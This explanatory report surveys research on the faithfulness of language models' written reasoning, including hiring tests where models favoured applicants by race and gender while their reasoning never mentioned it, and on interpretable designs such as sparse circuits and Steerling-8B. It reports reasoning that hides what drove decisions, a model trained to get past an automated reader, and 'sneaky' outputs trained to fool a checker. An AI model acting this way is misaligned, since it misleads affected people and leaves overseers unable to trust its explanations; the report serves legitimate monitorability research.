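Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. Models first learn to do this from pretraining text in which people work through problems, and from example conversations with worked solutions. Developers then train them on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. If the answer is correct, training makes every token of the attempt more likely, including the reasoning.

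Writing out its reasoning helps a model because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write down 1,410 (47 × 30) and 282 (47 × 6), then add them to get 1,692. If the model needs these intermediate results, the written reasoning is a fairly good account of how it reached the answer.

But the program checks only the answer, so it rewards any reasoning that leads up to a correct answer, whether or not that reasoning states what determined it. When a model can reach a decision without writing out any reasoning, the text before the decision may be a justification that played no part in it. Models are also trained on many human justifications, such as those in job rejections and political speeches, so they can easily produce convincing ones.

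### Race, gender and reasoning in a hiring test

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals bias when they screen job applicants. They took 111 real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The models decided whether to invite each applicant to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averages over all four.

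With simple prompts like those in earlier research, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The table shows the racial gap in interview rates, which favoured Black applicants wherever there was one.

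| Prompt | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open-weight models | Under 2 points |
| With details about Meta | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| With details about Meta, answer only yes or no | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, with reasoning before the answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not measurable |
| The same, with reasoning and a top-10% rule | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gap returned |

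The gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller, and they favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were the cause, but when they deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. Nobody has established where the preference came from.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been through the kind of reasoning training described above. In one scenario it invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when only the signal of race or gender changed, and again its reasoning never mentioned either.

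Some of those 63 changes may have had nothing to do with race or gender, because almost any change to a prompt can tip a close decision. But random changes would cancel out across many CVs, and these favoured the same groups. So for at least some applicants, the model's reasoning left out something that affected the outcome. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions. An employer that passed on the model's reasoning would give rejected applicants a clear but incomplete explanation.

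Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by editing the activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations for text about White people and for text about Black people. The difference between the two averages, suitably scaled, gives a direction u. For any list of activations v, the product v · u measures how far v lies along that direction. The edit moves every v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

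edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

If one group averages 3 along that direction and the other averages 1, b is 2, and the edit sets every applicant's value to 2. The other information in v stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

In the four open-weight models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on anonymised CVs in which the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, while Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

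The edit is better evidence than a probe because changing the activations changed the decisions. The models must have been using something along those directions, although the directions may also carry information that is only correlated with race or gender. Karvonen and Marks could not edit the commercial models because only the developers have access to those models' activations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact gaps probably don't apply to current ones.

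Bias sometimes appears in written reasoning. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) studied small reasoning models on BBQ and two other bias tests. In one case, the reasoning began by correctly stating that the text did not provide the answer, then drifted into stereotypes about age and technology and ended in a biased answer. Three annotators examined 300 examples of faulty reasoning and found repeated stereotypes in 85% and irrelevant or invented details in 74%.

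The difference may be due to the task. BBQ offers hardly any respectable reason for choosing the stereotyped person, so a model that does so has little to write except the stereotype. When a model judges a CV, it can cite any of dozens of respectable reasons instead. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be least reliable for the kind of decision that people most want explained.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

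A developer who finds prejudice in a model's reasoning might have a second model score the reasoning and penalise prejudiced passages. The main model can then raise its score just as much by leaving the prejudice out of the text as by becoming less prejudiced, and leaving it out may require a much smaller change to the model. The model's decisions could therefore stay the same while its reasoning looks cleaner, and the developer would have less information about how it makes them.

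Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's answer. For a single answer, the amount can be written as:

information = log₂ (probability of the answer given prompt and reasoning ÷ probability given the prompt alone)

If a model would reject an applicant with a probability of 50% based on the CV alone and 90% once the reasoning is added, the reasoning supplies log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. No judge rates the text, so the model isn't rewarded for making it look good to one. The team tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and the reasoning improved in all three. One of those models had become less informative because earlier training had taught it to get past an automated reader.

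Even so, reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without naming its cause. A reader can predict the decision from "This applicant lacks leadership experience, so I will reject her", but the sentence is unfaithful if the model rejected her because of her name. Bakker and Anwar's reward should discourage reasoning that has little to do with the answer, but it would not necessarily have exposed the bias in the hiring test.

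### When models need to write less

Better pretraining may make written reasoning a poorer explanation even if developers never reward it for its looks. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can solve more without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

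perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so a developer can't avoid the side effect by pretraining less well without ending up with a weaker model.

Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. In looping, for example, the model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it does more computation that doesn't appear in the text. Wang and colleagues also found that later training, including training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling the content of its reasoning when asked to. They call both abilities imperfect indicators of how much people can learn from the reasoning.

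Other evidence fits the finding about pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results that link lower perplexity with more ability to work without written reasoning, and urges all leading developers to publish the figures for their own models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This trend should also worry developers, because they read written reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour. In the multiplication example, a model that can do the whole calculation internally no longer needs to write 1,410 and 282. If it still writes them, they may have nothing to do with how it got the answer.

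### Commercial obstacles

Users of commercial models often can't read the original reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead and gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the original. This concern is realistic, because a rival can train its own model on the raw text and acquire some of the ability without paying for the original training. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this by using the output of its own model, R1, to turn smaller Llama and Qwen models into reasoning models. Luo and colleagues ran their tests on models made this way.

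A model's written reasoning may leave out what mattered to its answer, and a summary may leave out or smooth over parts of that reasoning. Users who see only the summary cannot tell which of the two happened. A company could give auditors the raw text under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep the text from rivals, but its customers would still have to trust the auditors' account.

Reasoning also makes answers slower and more expensive. If an answer takes 300 tokens and the reasoning before it takes 3,000, the model generates 11 times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone. At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 33 seconds instead of three. Developers therefore have an incentive to train models to reason more briefly. Compression of this kind made the reasoning less informative in another of Bakker and Anwar's three models.

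Customers can test prompts without access to the raw reasoning or the activations, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. At ten runs per version, a ten-word headline takes 110 runs to test word by word, and testing all 45 pairs of words takes another 450. For rare problems such as toxic output, Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs per version, which would bring the total to 5,600. A CV has hundreds of words, so an employer would have to test whole sentences or only a few suspicious details, such as the name.

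## Building a model so that its workings can be read

A developer who wants more than after-the-fact explanations can give a model parts that people can read, either by designing them in before pretraining or by adapting a pretrained model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys such designs and requires that the readable part lie on the path from input to output, so that changing it directly changes the output. A probe doesn't qualify, because deleting it has no effect on the output.

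### Five design approaches

The survey calls its first approach functional transparency, which means building a model from calculations that people can follow. One example is the B-cos language model, which researchers make by adapting a pretrained model. Each unit in a B-cos model compares its input with its weights and calculates c, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match. The unit's output is proportional to c raised to the power B. With B = 2, a match of 0.9 counts as 0.81, but a match of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. Weak matches therefore add very little to the output, which makes it easier to see which evidence the model used.

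Concept alignment ties numerical values inside the model to concepts that people have named. CB-LLM, for example, predicts named concepts from the text and bases its output on them. No list of concepts covers everything in language, so CB-LLM also has an unlabelled side channel, and training is meant to remove information about the named concepts from that channel.

Representational decomposability means keeping different meanings in separate parts of the model. A Backpack model stores several lists of numbers for each word, one for each of its senses, and predicts text from a weighted sum of these lists. One sense of "bank" might make "loan" more likely, while another makes "river" more likely. A developer can edit one sense without changing the others, but the design has trouble with meanings that aren't a sum of word senses.

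Explicit modularization divides the model into separate modules, as in a mixture of experts, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Developers usually choose this design for efficiency and train the router to spread tokens evenly, so an expert may have no recognisable subject. MONET uses a very large number of tiny experts so that each can specialise in something narrow.

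Latent sparsity induction keeps the ordinary transformer but forces it to use few of its connections. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers take this approach.

### A circuit small enough to draw

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

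For each of 20 simple tasks, the OpenAI team then searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task. They froze every other part at its average value, so it carried no information about the current text. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

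1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end, where a positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

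The circuits pass the survey's test. The models could still do the tasks when the team froze everything outside the circuits, but did much worse when the team removed only them.

One circuit also helped the team predict a mistake. To decide whether a list was inside another list, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Extra text should therefore weaken the signal, and the model did start closing brackets wrongly in longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

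Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied closely took a researcher about a day, and the tasks those circuits perform are all far simpler than judging a job application. The team thinks weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also begun linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model, but that would again be an explanation after the fact.

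### Labelling a trillion tokens

Concept layers already work in much larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The paper sets stricter requirements than the survey's test. Changing a readable part must change the output by the amount the explanation predicts, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in training. Each part's name must accurately describe its content, and the readable parts must account for enough of the output.

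The team first needed a list of concepts, which it made in four steps:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them about 150 tokens long or somewhat longer.
2. An existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags.
3. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" belonged together. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters.
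4. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates.

This left about 33,600 concepts. The team added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732. A smaller model then labelled the training data, which came to about 11 billion passages and more than a trillion tokens.

The labels fit the passages only roughly. Mistral Small rated the fit from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, and the original ones 3.50. Mistral Small may have been too generous, because the labels were based on its own tags, but people who rated small samples of the original labels gave scores about 0.4 higher.

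### The concept layer

For each token, Steerling-8B's transformer calculates an internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes this list straight to the output layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits the state into three parts:

state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The layer calculates a strength between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 known concepts and multiplies it by the concept's direction, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. It does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and develop during training. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones. The remainder is the part that these concepts don't account for.

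The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each word's score splits in the same way:

score = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unknown concepts + contribution of the remainder

The three parts always add up exactly to the original state, but this alone does not make the model readable. A model could keep every concept near zero and rely entirely on the remainder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no remainder. The later team tried leaving the remainder out but kept it because the model performed worse without it.

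### Training the layer to use its concepts

To make the model use its concepts, the team trained it to minimise the sum of four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts text. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, whereas most language models predict the next one.
- The concept loss compares the strengths of the known concepts with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder.
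- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not carry the same information.

A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. The concept loss therefore uses the chance that the concept occurs at least once. If the concept's strengths at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3), or about 78%. If the passage has the label, the loss for that concept is −ln(0.78), or about 0.25.

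The team also switched off the remainder at random during training so that the model could not depend on it. For part of the training, the team replaced the layer's own strengths with the labels. This was meant to reduce concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name does not indicate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

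A trial with a smaller model suggests that continuing to use the labels during pretraining helps concepts match their names. The match scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the team phased the labels out completely, compared with 3.7 when it kept using them half the time. The independence loss is a weaker safeguard because it detects only linear relationships. Known and unknown concepts can still share information in nonlinear ways without a penalty.

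### Suppressing "gender"

Suppose the model is completing a note about a woman's loan application, and the word "rejected" has a score of 3.1. A developer sets the strength of the concept "gender" to zero to see what happens without it.

| Source of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "income" | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| "gender" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.1 | 2.5 |

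The developer has to hold the remainder fixed, because recalculating it would put back what the edit removed. If the other words' scores stay the same, the odds of "rejected" are multiplied by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, so a probability of 50% would become 35%.

This edit removes only what passes through the concept named "gender". The transformer calculated the strength of "income" from the whole application, including the applicant's name. Suppose a man with the same income applies, and "rejected" gets 1.3 from "income", nothing from "gender" and 0.7 from the unknown concepts, a total of 2.0. The edit reduces the gap between the two applicants from 1.1 points to 0.5. The explanation now attributes all of the remaining gap to "income", although both applicants earn the same.

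To detect this, a developer can use the method Ismail and colleagues describe for estimating how much each word in the prompt contributes to a concept's strength. If the applicant's name contributes a lot to "income", that concept probably encodes more than income. The developer can also suppress "gender", repeat a paired-prompt test and measure the gap that remains.

### Tracing an output to its sources

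Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people can understand and to the training data. Only the trace to concepts is exact, because it lists the concepts' contributions to the token's score.

The method estimates how much a word in the prompt affected the output. It starts with a placeholder instead of the word, moves in small steps towards the actual word, and adds up the effects on the output. Steerling-8B constantly processed this placeholder in training, where it stood for a hidden token. An ordinary model has no such placeholder, so its response to a blank may reveal little about the missing word.

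The trace to training data is weaker. The system searches the 11 billion training passages for those most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this shows similarity, not influence. The model might have written the same sentence without seeing the passage, so a publisher could not use the trace to prove that its article caused an output.

### How good the explanations are

The team measured the explanations after pretraining, after a shorter stage called mid-training, and after post-training.

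| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score from known and unknown concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between known concepts and their names (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The first measure adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

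share = (known + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown + remainder)

The measure does not show how much of a prediction passes through named concepts. In the loan example, named concepts contribute 2.4 of the 3.1 points, or 77%, but the measure is 100% because the remainder is zero. It would still be 100% if named concepts contributed 0.1 points and unknown ones 3.0. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure, so the average share of named concepts is at most 89.3% and could be much lower.

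For the second measure, Mistral Small rated how well the words that a concept favours most matched its name. A score of 3 means a partial match and 4 means a good match with some noise, so the typical concept's match is close to good. The third measure became much worse in post-training, so the named and unnamed concepts overlap most in the version that answers questions. Suppressing "gender" in that version may have less effect because unnamed concepts carry some of the same information.

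The paper also reports a concept loss of 0.002. A loss this low means little by itself, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. If ten were present, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.003.

### What the human judges found

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that occur unusually often in passages labelled with it. Nine people who saw only these lists named each concept they were shown and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and saw mostly noise in 17%.

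Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small's name for the concept | 3.98 |
| Name written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

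Mistral Small's names for the concepts were therefore at least as good as people's, and clearly better than the names of related concepts. But the word lists came from labelled training passages, not from Steerling-8B's own calculations, so the study tests the labels more than the model. A stricter test would be to show people the model's explanation for one output and ask them to predict what it would do if the prompt changed.

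### Whether the concepts drive the output

Training a layer to match labels could make a model look readable when it isn't. The concept layer uses one set of parameters to detect a concept and another to affect the output. It could therefore learn to detect "gender" reliably, as the concept loss rewards, while the model's choice of words depended mainly on unknown concepts. Rewarding written reasoning for looking good carries a similar risk.

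Steering experiments provide some evidence on this. Guide Labs steers the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the internal states in the later layers of the transformer. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that the team does this only at positions where the model has not yet chosen a token, which helps preserve the quality of the text. The team tested 72 randomly chosen concepts and used Mistral Small to rate the results on a scale from 0 to 2.

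| Version | Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining | Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After mid-training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The concepts' directions clearly affect what the model writes. But in the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the team added their directions. The objection was therefore at least partly right for those concepts. The team links these failures to rarer concepts.

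The model's pretraining had not included such a push, so the team added four short phases of it to mid-training. In these phases, the team added a concept's direction and trained the model to detect the concept and favour its typical words. The team also compared two shorter runs, one with these phases and one without. The phases raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. Most of the improvement in the concept score therefore probably came from other changes in mid-training.

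These results rule out the extreme version of the objection, that the concepts have no effect. They do not show that named concepts determine what the model writes without steering, especially since the later version was trained to respond to steering. A better test would take many ordinary outputs, remove the named concept that contributed most to each, and compare the effect with removing a random concept.

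Steering can also have side effects. Subtracting a concept lowers the scores of words that the concept makes more likely, but raises the scores of words it makes less likely. When the team subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The team now changes only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely. In the loan example, this would lower the score of a word that "gender" makes more likely and leave the other scores unchanged.

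### Who chooses the concepts, and what stays unnamed

The choice of documents largely determined the list of concepts. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700. The 38 demographic labels came from a list the team wrote, and may be too few for a detailed audit. Because the team fixed the list of concepts before pretraining, adding one properly would require new labels and more training.

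People cannot check most of the labels on 11 billion passages. Mistakes affect what the model learns, because the concept loss treats a concept as absent when its label is missing. If the labelling model fails to label "gender" in a passage, training weakens the named concept there and pushes the information into the unknown concepts.

The model has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names the unknown ones afterwards from the words they make more likely. One responds to British spelling, another to words for "you" in six languages, and another to broken characters. Unknown concepts typically score 0.20 to 0.30 on the company's measure of coherence, and known ones 0.35 to 0.45. The names are after-the-fact explanations, so they need the same checks as any other after-the-fact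 explanation.

The 32 transformer layers before the concept layer are also no more readable than those of an ordinary model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer might show that a lack of "leadership experience" counted against a job applicant, but not how the model decided that the applicant lacked it. OpenAI's sparse circuits show such intermediate steps, but so far only for tasks about as simple as closing a quotation mark.

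## What explainability costs in performance

The best readable model cannot beat the best unrestricted one, but on some tasks it may match it. Training searches for the parameters that predict the data best, and each extra requirement, such as passing predictions through named concepts, rules out some of the candidates. Many developers assume that a readable model therefore has to be weaker, but the restriction alone does not determine how large the gap is or whether there is one.

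### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University is the best-known critic of the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that people should base such decisions on models that are readable from the start, not on opaque models with explanations added later. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once the whole process of working with data is taken into account. People who can read a model notice mistakes, such as a wrongly coded column, and can fix them and retrain it, so the readable model may end up more accurate. However, the paper accepts that very sparse models, which use only a few pieces of information, almost always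 lose some accuracy.

Rudin's argument works best for tables of structured data, such as one listing loan applicants' age, income and missed payments. People chose those columns before training because they matter, so a short list of rules can often perform as well as a far more complex model.

Text has no such columns. A token such as "not" means little by itself, so a language model has to learn from billions of examples which combinations of tokens matter. It also has to choose among a hundred thousand or more tokens at every step, whereas a loan model makes one decision per applicant. Rudin's examples include computer vision, where the input is also raw, but recognising what is in a picture is a much narrower task than generating one. Her evidence is therefore relevant to an employer that screens applicants from a table of qualifications, but it isn't enough to establish whether explainability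 would reduce a generative model's performance.

According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she also co-wrote, some organisations avoid readable models because they want to keep their models as trade secrets, and others because they expect to lose accuracy. These reasons may apply more widely.

### How Steerling-8B compares with ordinary models

Steerling-8B, the concept-layer model from the previous section, is the largest available test. Madsen and colleagues compared its average test scores with those of open models of similar size. The peer averages in the last row are calculated from their figures.

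| Model | Base version, seven tests | Version that follows instructions, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Average of the peers | 57.8 | 45.4 |

The team reports that the base version of Steerling-8B is within about 10% of its peers, although each peer was trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That figure is roughly right for the peers' average, but the base version is 23% behind OLMo 2. The instruction-following version is 26% behind the average of its peers. The two comparisons share only four tests, so they are not strictly comparable, but the version people would use seems to be further behind.

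These gaps do not measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, because Guide Labs did not train the same model without one. Steerling-8B was also trained with less computing power than its peers, and the team made some ordinary mistakes in pretraining. They used too little mathematics and code in the data and hid too many tokens late in the run, after which scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. Mid-training on a better mixture raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0% to 44.4%. Those gains are larger than the gap between Steerling-8B and most of its peers.

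The repairs also provide little support for Rudin's claim that readable models are easier to fix. The team traced the lost knowledge and weak mathematics by examining test scores, the training schedule and the amount of data from each source, which it could also have done with an ordinary model.

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters and, by the team's formula, about 3% of the computation in training. With the same list of concepts, its share of the parameters would fall below 1% in the largest models. But a larger model may need a longer list, and the team hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept has two sets of 4,096 parameters, so a million concepts would need about 8.2 billion, as many as the whole current model. These figures also leave out the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

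### Whether the cost grows with scale

A developer planning a very large model needs to know whether the cost of readability stays the same as models grow. Developers usually measure this with the language loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Suppose the loss of an ordinary model falls with computing power C as follows:

loss = a × C^(−0.05)

If a readable design has a 1% higher loss at every scale, the developer can make up for it by multiplying the computing power by k, where:

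k^(−0.05) = 1/1.01, so k = 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22

The design therefore needs 22% more computing power, whatever the size of the model. Suppose another readable design starts level with the ordinary model, but its loss falls as C^(−0.048) instead of C^(−0.05). It then needs C^(0.05/0.048), or about C^1.042, to match an ordinary model trained with C.

| Computing power, relative to a small trial | Extra needed with a fixed 1% penalty | Extra needed with the worse exponent |
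|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 10 | 22% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% | 78% |

The second design appears to have a smaller penalty in small trials, but in large runs its penalty is far larger than the first design's. Real losses also approach a floor that no amount of computing power can lower, and near that floor even a fixed 1% penalty takes more computing power to make up.

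Madsen and colleagues looked for this kind of growing performance gap by comparing four families of models. One ordinary family predicted the next token, and another filled in hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. The other two families added a concept layer to these designs. For each family, the team trained models of four to six sizes at each of four computing budgets, then fitted a curve to the lowest losses.

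| Type of model | Loss exponent, ordinary | Loss exponent, with concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fills in hidden tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 |

As models grew, the loss fell faster with the concept layer than without it, so the performance penalty appeared to shrink. The team attributes this to a bias in the smallest models. Every model had the same list of concepts, so in a model with 10 million other parameters, the concept layer made up about 89% of the total. Such models perform poorly for their budget, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper than it is.

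The evidence does not fully support the team's conclusion that readability imposes a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. The gap between two curves with different exponents changes as computing power grows, so a change in the exponent is not a fixed offset. Taken literally, these curves imply that models with concept layers would eventually outperform ordinary ones, which is implausible. The bias may also have steepened the curves by 0.01 or more, enough to hide a true worsening of 0.002 like the one in the example.

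The fits also cover a narrow range of compute budgets, about a factor of 50, although the paper describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude. Families with and without a concept layer overlap from roughly 10^19 to 10^20 operations. Over that range, an exponent worse by 0.002 changes the loss by less than half a percent.

Another exponent describes how the best model size grows with the computing budget. For models that predict the next token, it was 0.528 without the concept layer and 0.621 with it. If the difference is real, a thousandfold increase in computing power would make the best size grow almost twice as much with the layer as without it. Larger models cost more to run each time someone uses them.

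Steerling-8B used about 250 times the budget of the largest trial, so it tests how well the trials predict a real model. The team's better formula, which includes a floor, predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, or 4% worse, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation. However, nobody knows what loss an ordinary model would have achieved with the same data and budget.

The obvious experiment is to train that ordinary model for comparison. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the price that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assumes for a different Nvidia chip, another run would cost about $320,000. Ideally, researchers would repeat the comparison at several model sizes and continue it through preference and reasoning training. Steerling-8B had neither, so it is unclear whether its concepts would keep their meanings when training rewards only good answers.

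### What a strict concept layer loses

Guide Labs kept the remainder, Steerling-8B's side channel, because the model performed worse without it. In a trial model with about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the side channel lowered the HellaSwag score from about 36% to 31%. Guessing among the test's four possible endings would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

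In return, the concepts accounted for 100% of each prediction instead of roughly 80%. Even this version was not fully readable, because it kept its unnamed concepts. The team did not include a version restricted to the 33,732 named concepts, which would probably have lost more performance.

Information can also bypass the named concepts without a side channel. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) presents ways to measure this concept leakage. The paper examines concept embedding models, which recover accuracy by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single one. These models leak information about the final answer by design, and the paper finds that information also leaks between concepts. A developer whose strict concept model is surprisingly accurate should therefore check for leakage before concluding that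 making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

Some improvements in readability seem not to reduce performance. In a trial, Guide Labs kept using the concept labels to help the concepts match their names, and test scores stayed about the same. Training the model to respond to steering also left scores on five tests almost unchanged. The large loss came from requiring the concepts to explain everything.

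### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that their weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. By that estimate, if an ordinary model cost $300,000 to train, a weight-sparse model of similar ability would cost $30 million to $300 million.

Sparse models are inefficient partly because GPUs are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save little work. The training method also wastes computation by calculating adjustments for weights that it then sets to zero, and it leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect better methods and software to reduce this inefficiency, but they don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

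The circuits have stayed readable only in models with up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has thousands of times as many parameters. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero parameters did improve its text prediction and make its circuits smaller. But a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the need for extra computing power and the limit on size as unsolved problems. The OpenAI team has the more modest goal of building a series of readable models to study, up to the ability of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

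These results support the view that readable models must be weaker, but under an especially demanding definition of readability, in which people can follow every step of a calculation.

### What legible reasoning costs

Developers can make written reasoning easier to follow without changing a model's architecture. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to check. The team then trained the model together with a smaller one that acted as a checker. Each round had two steps:

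1. The checker learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The main model practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled it. The next checker trained on both kinds.

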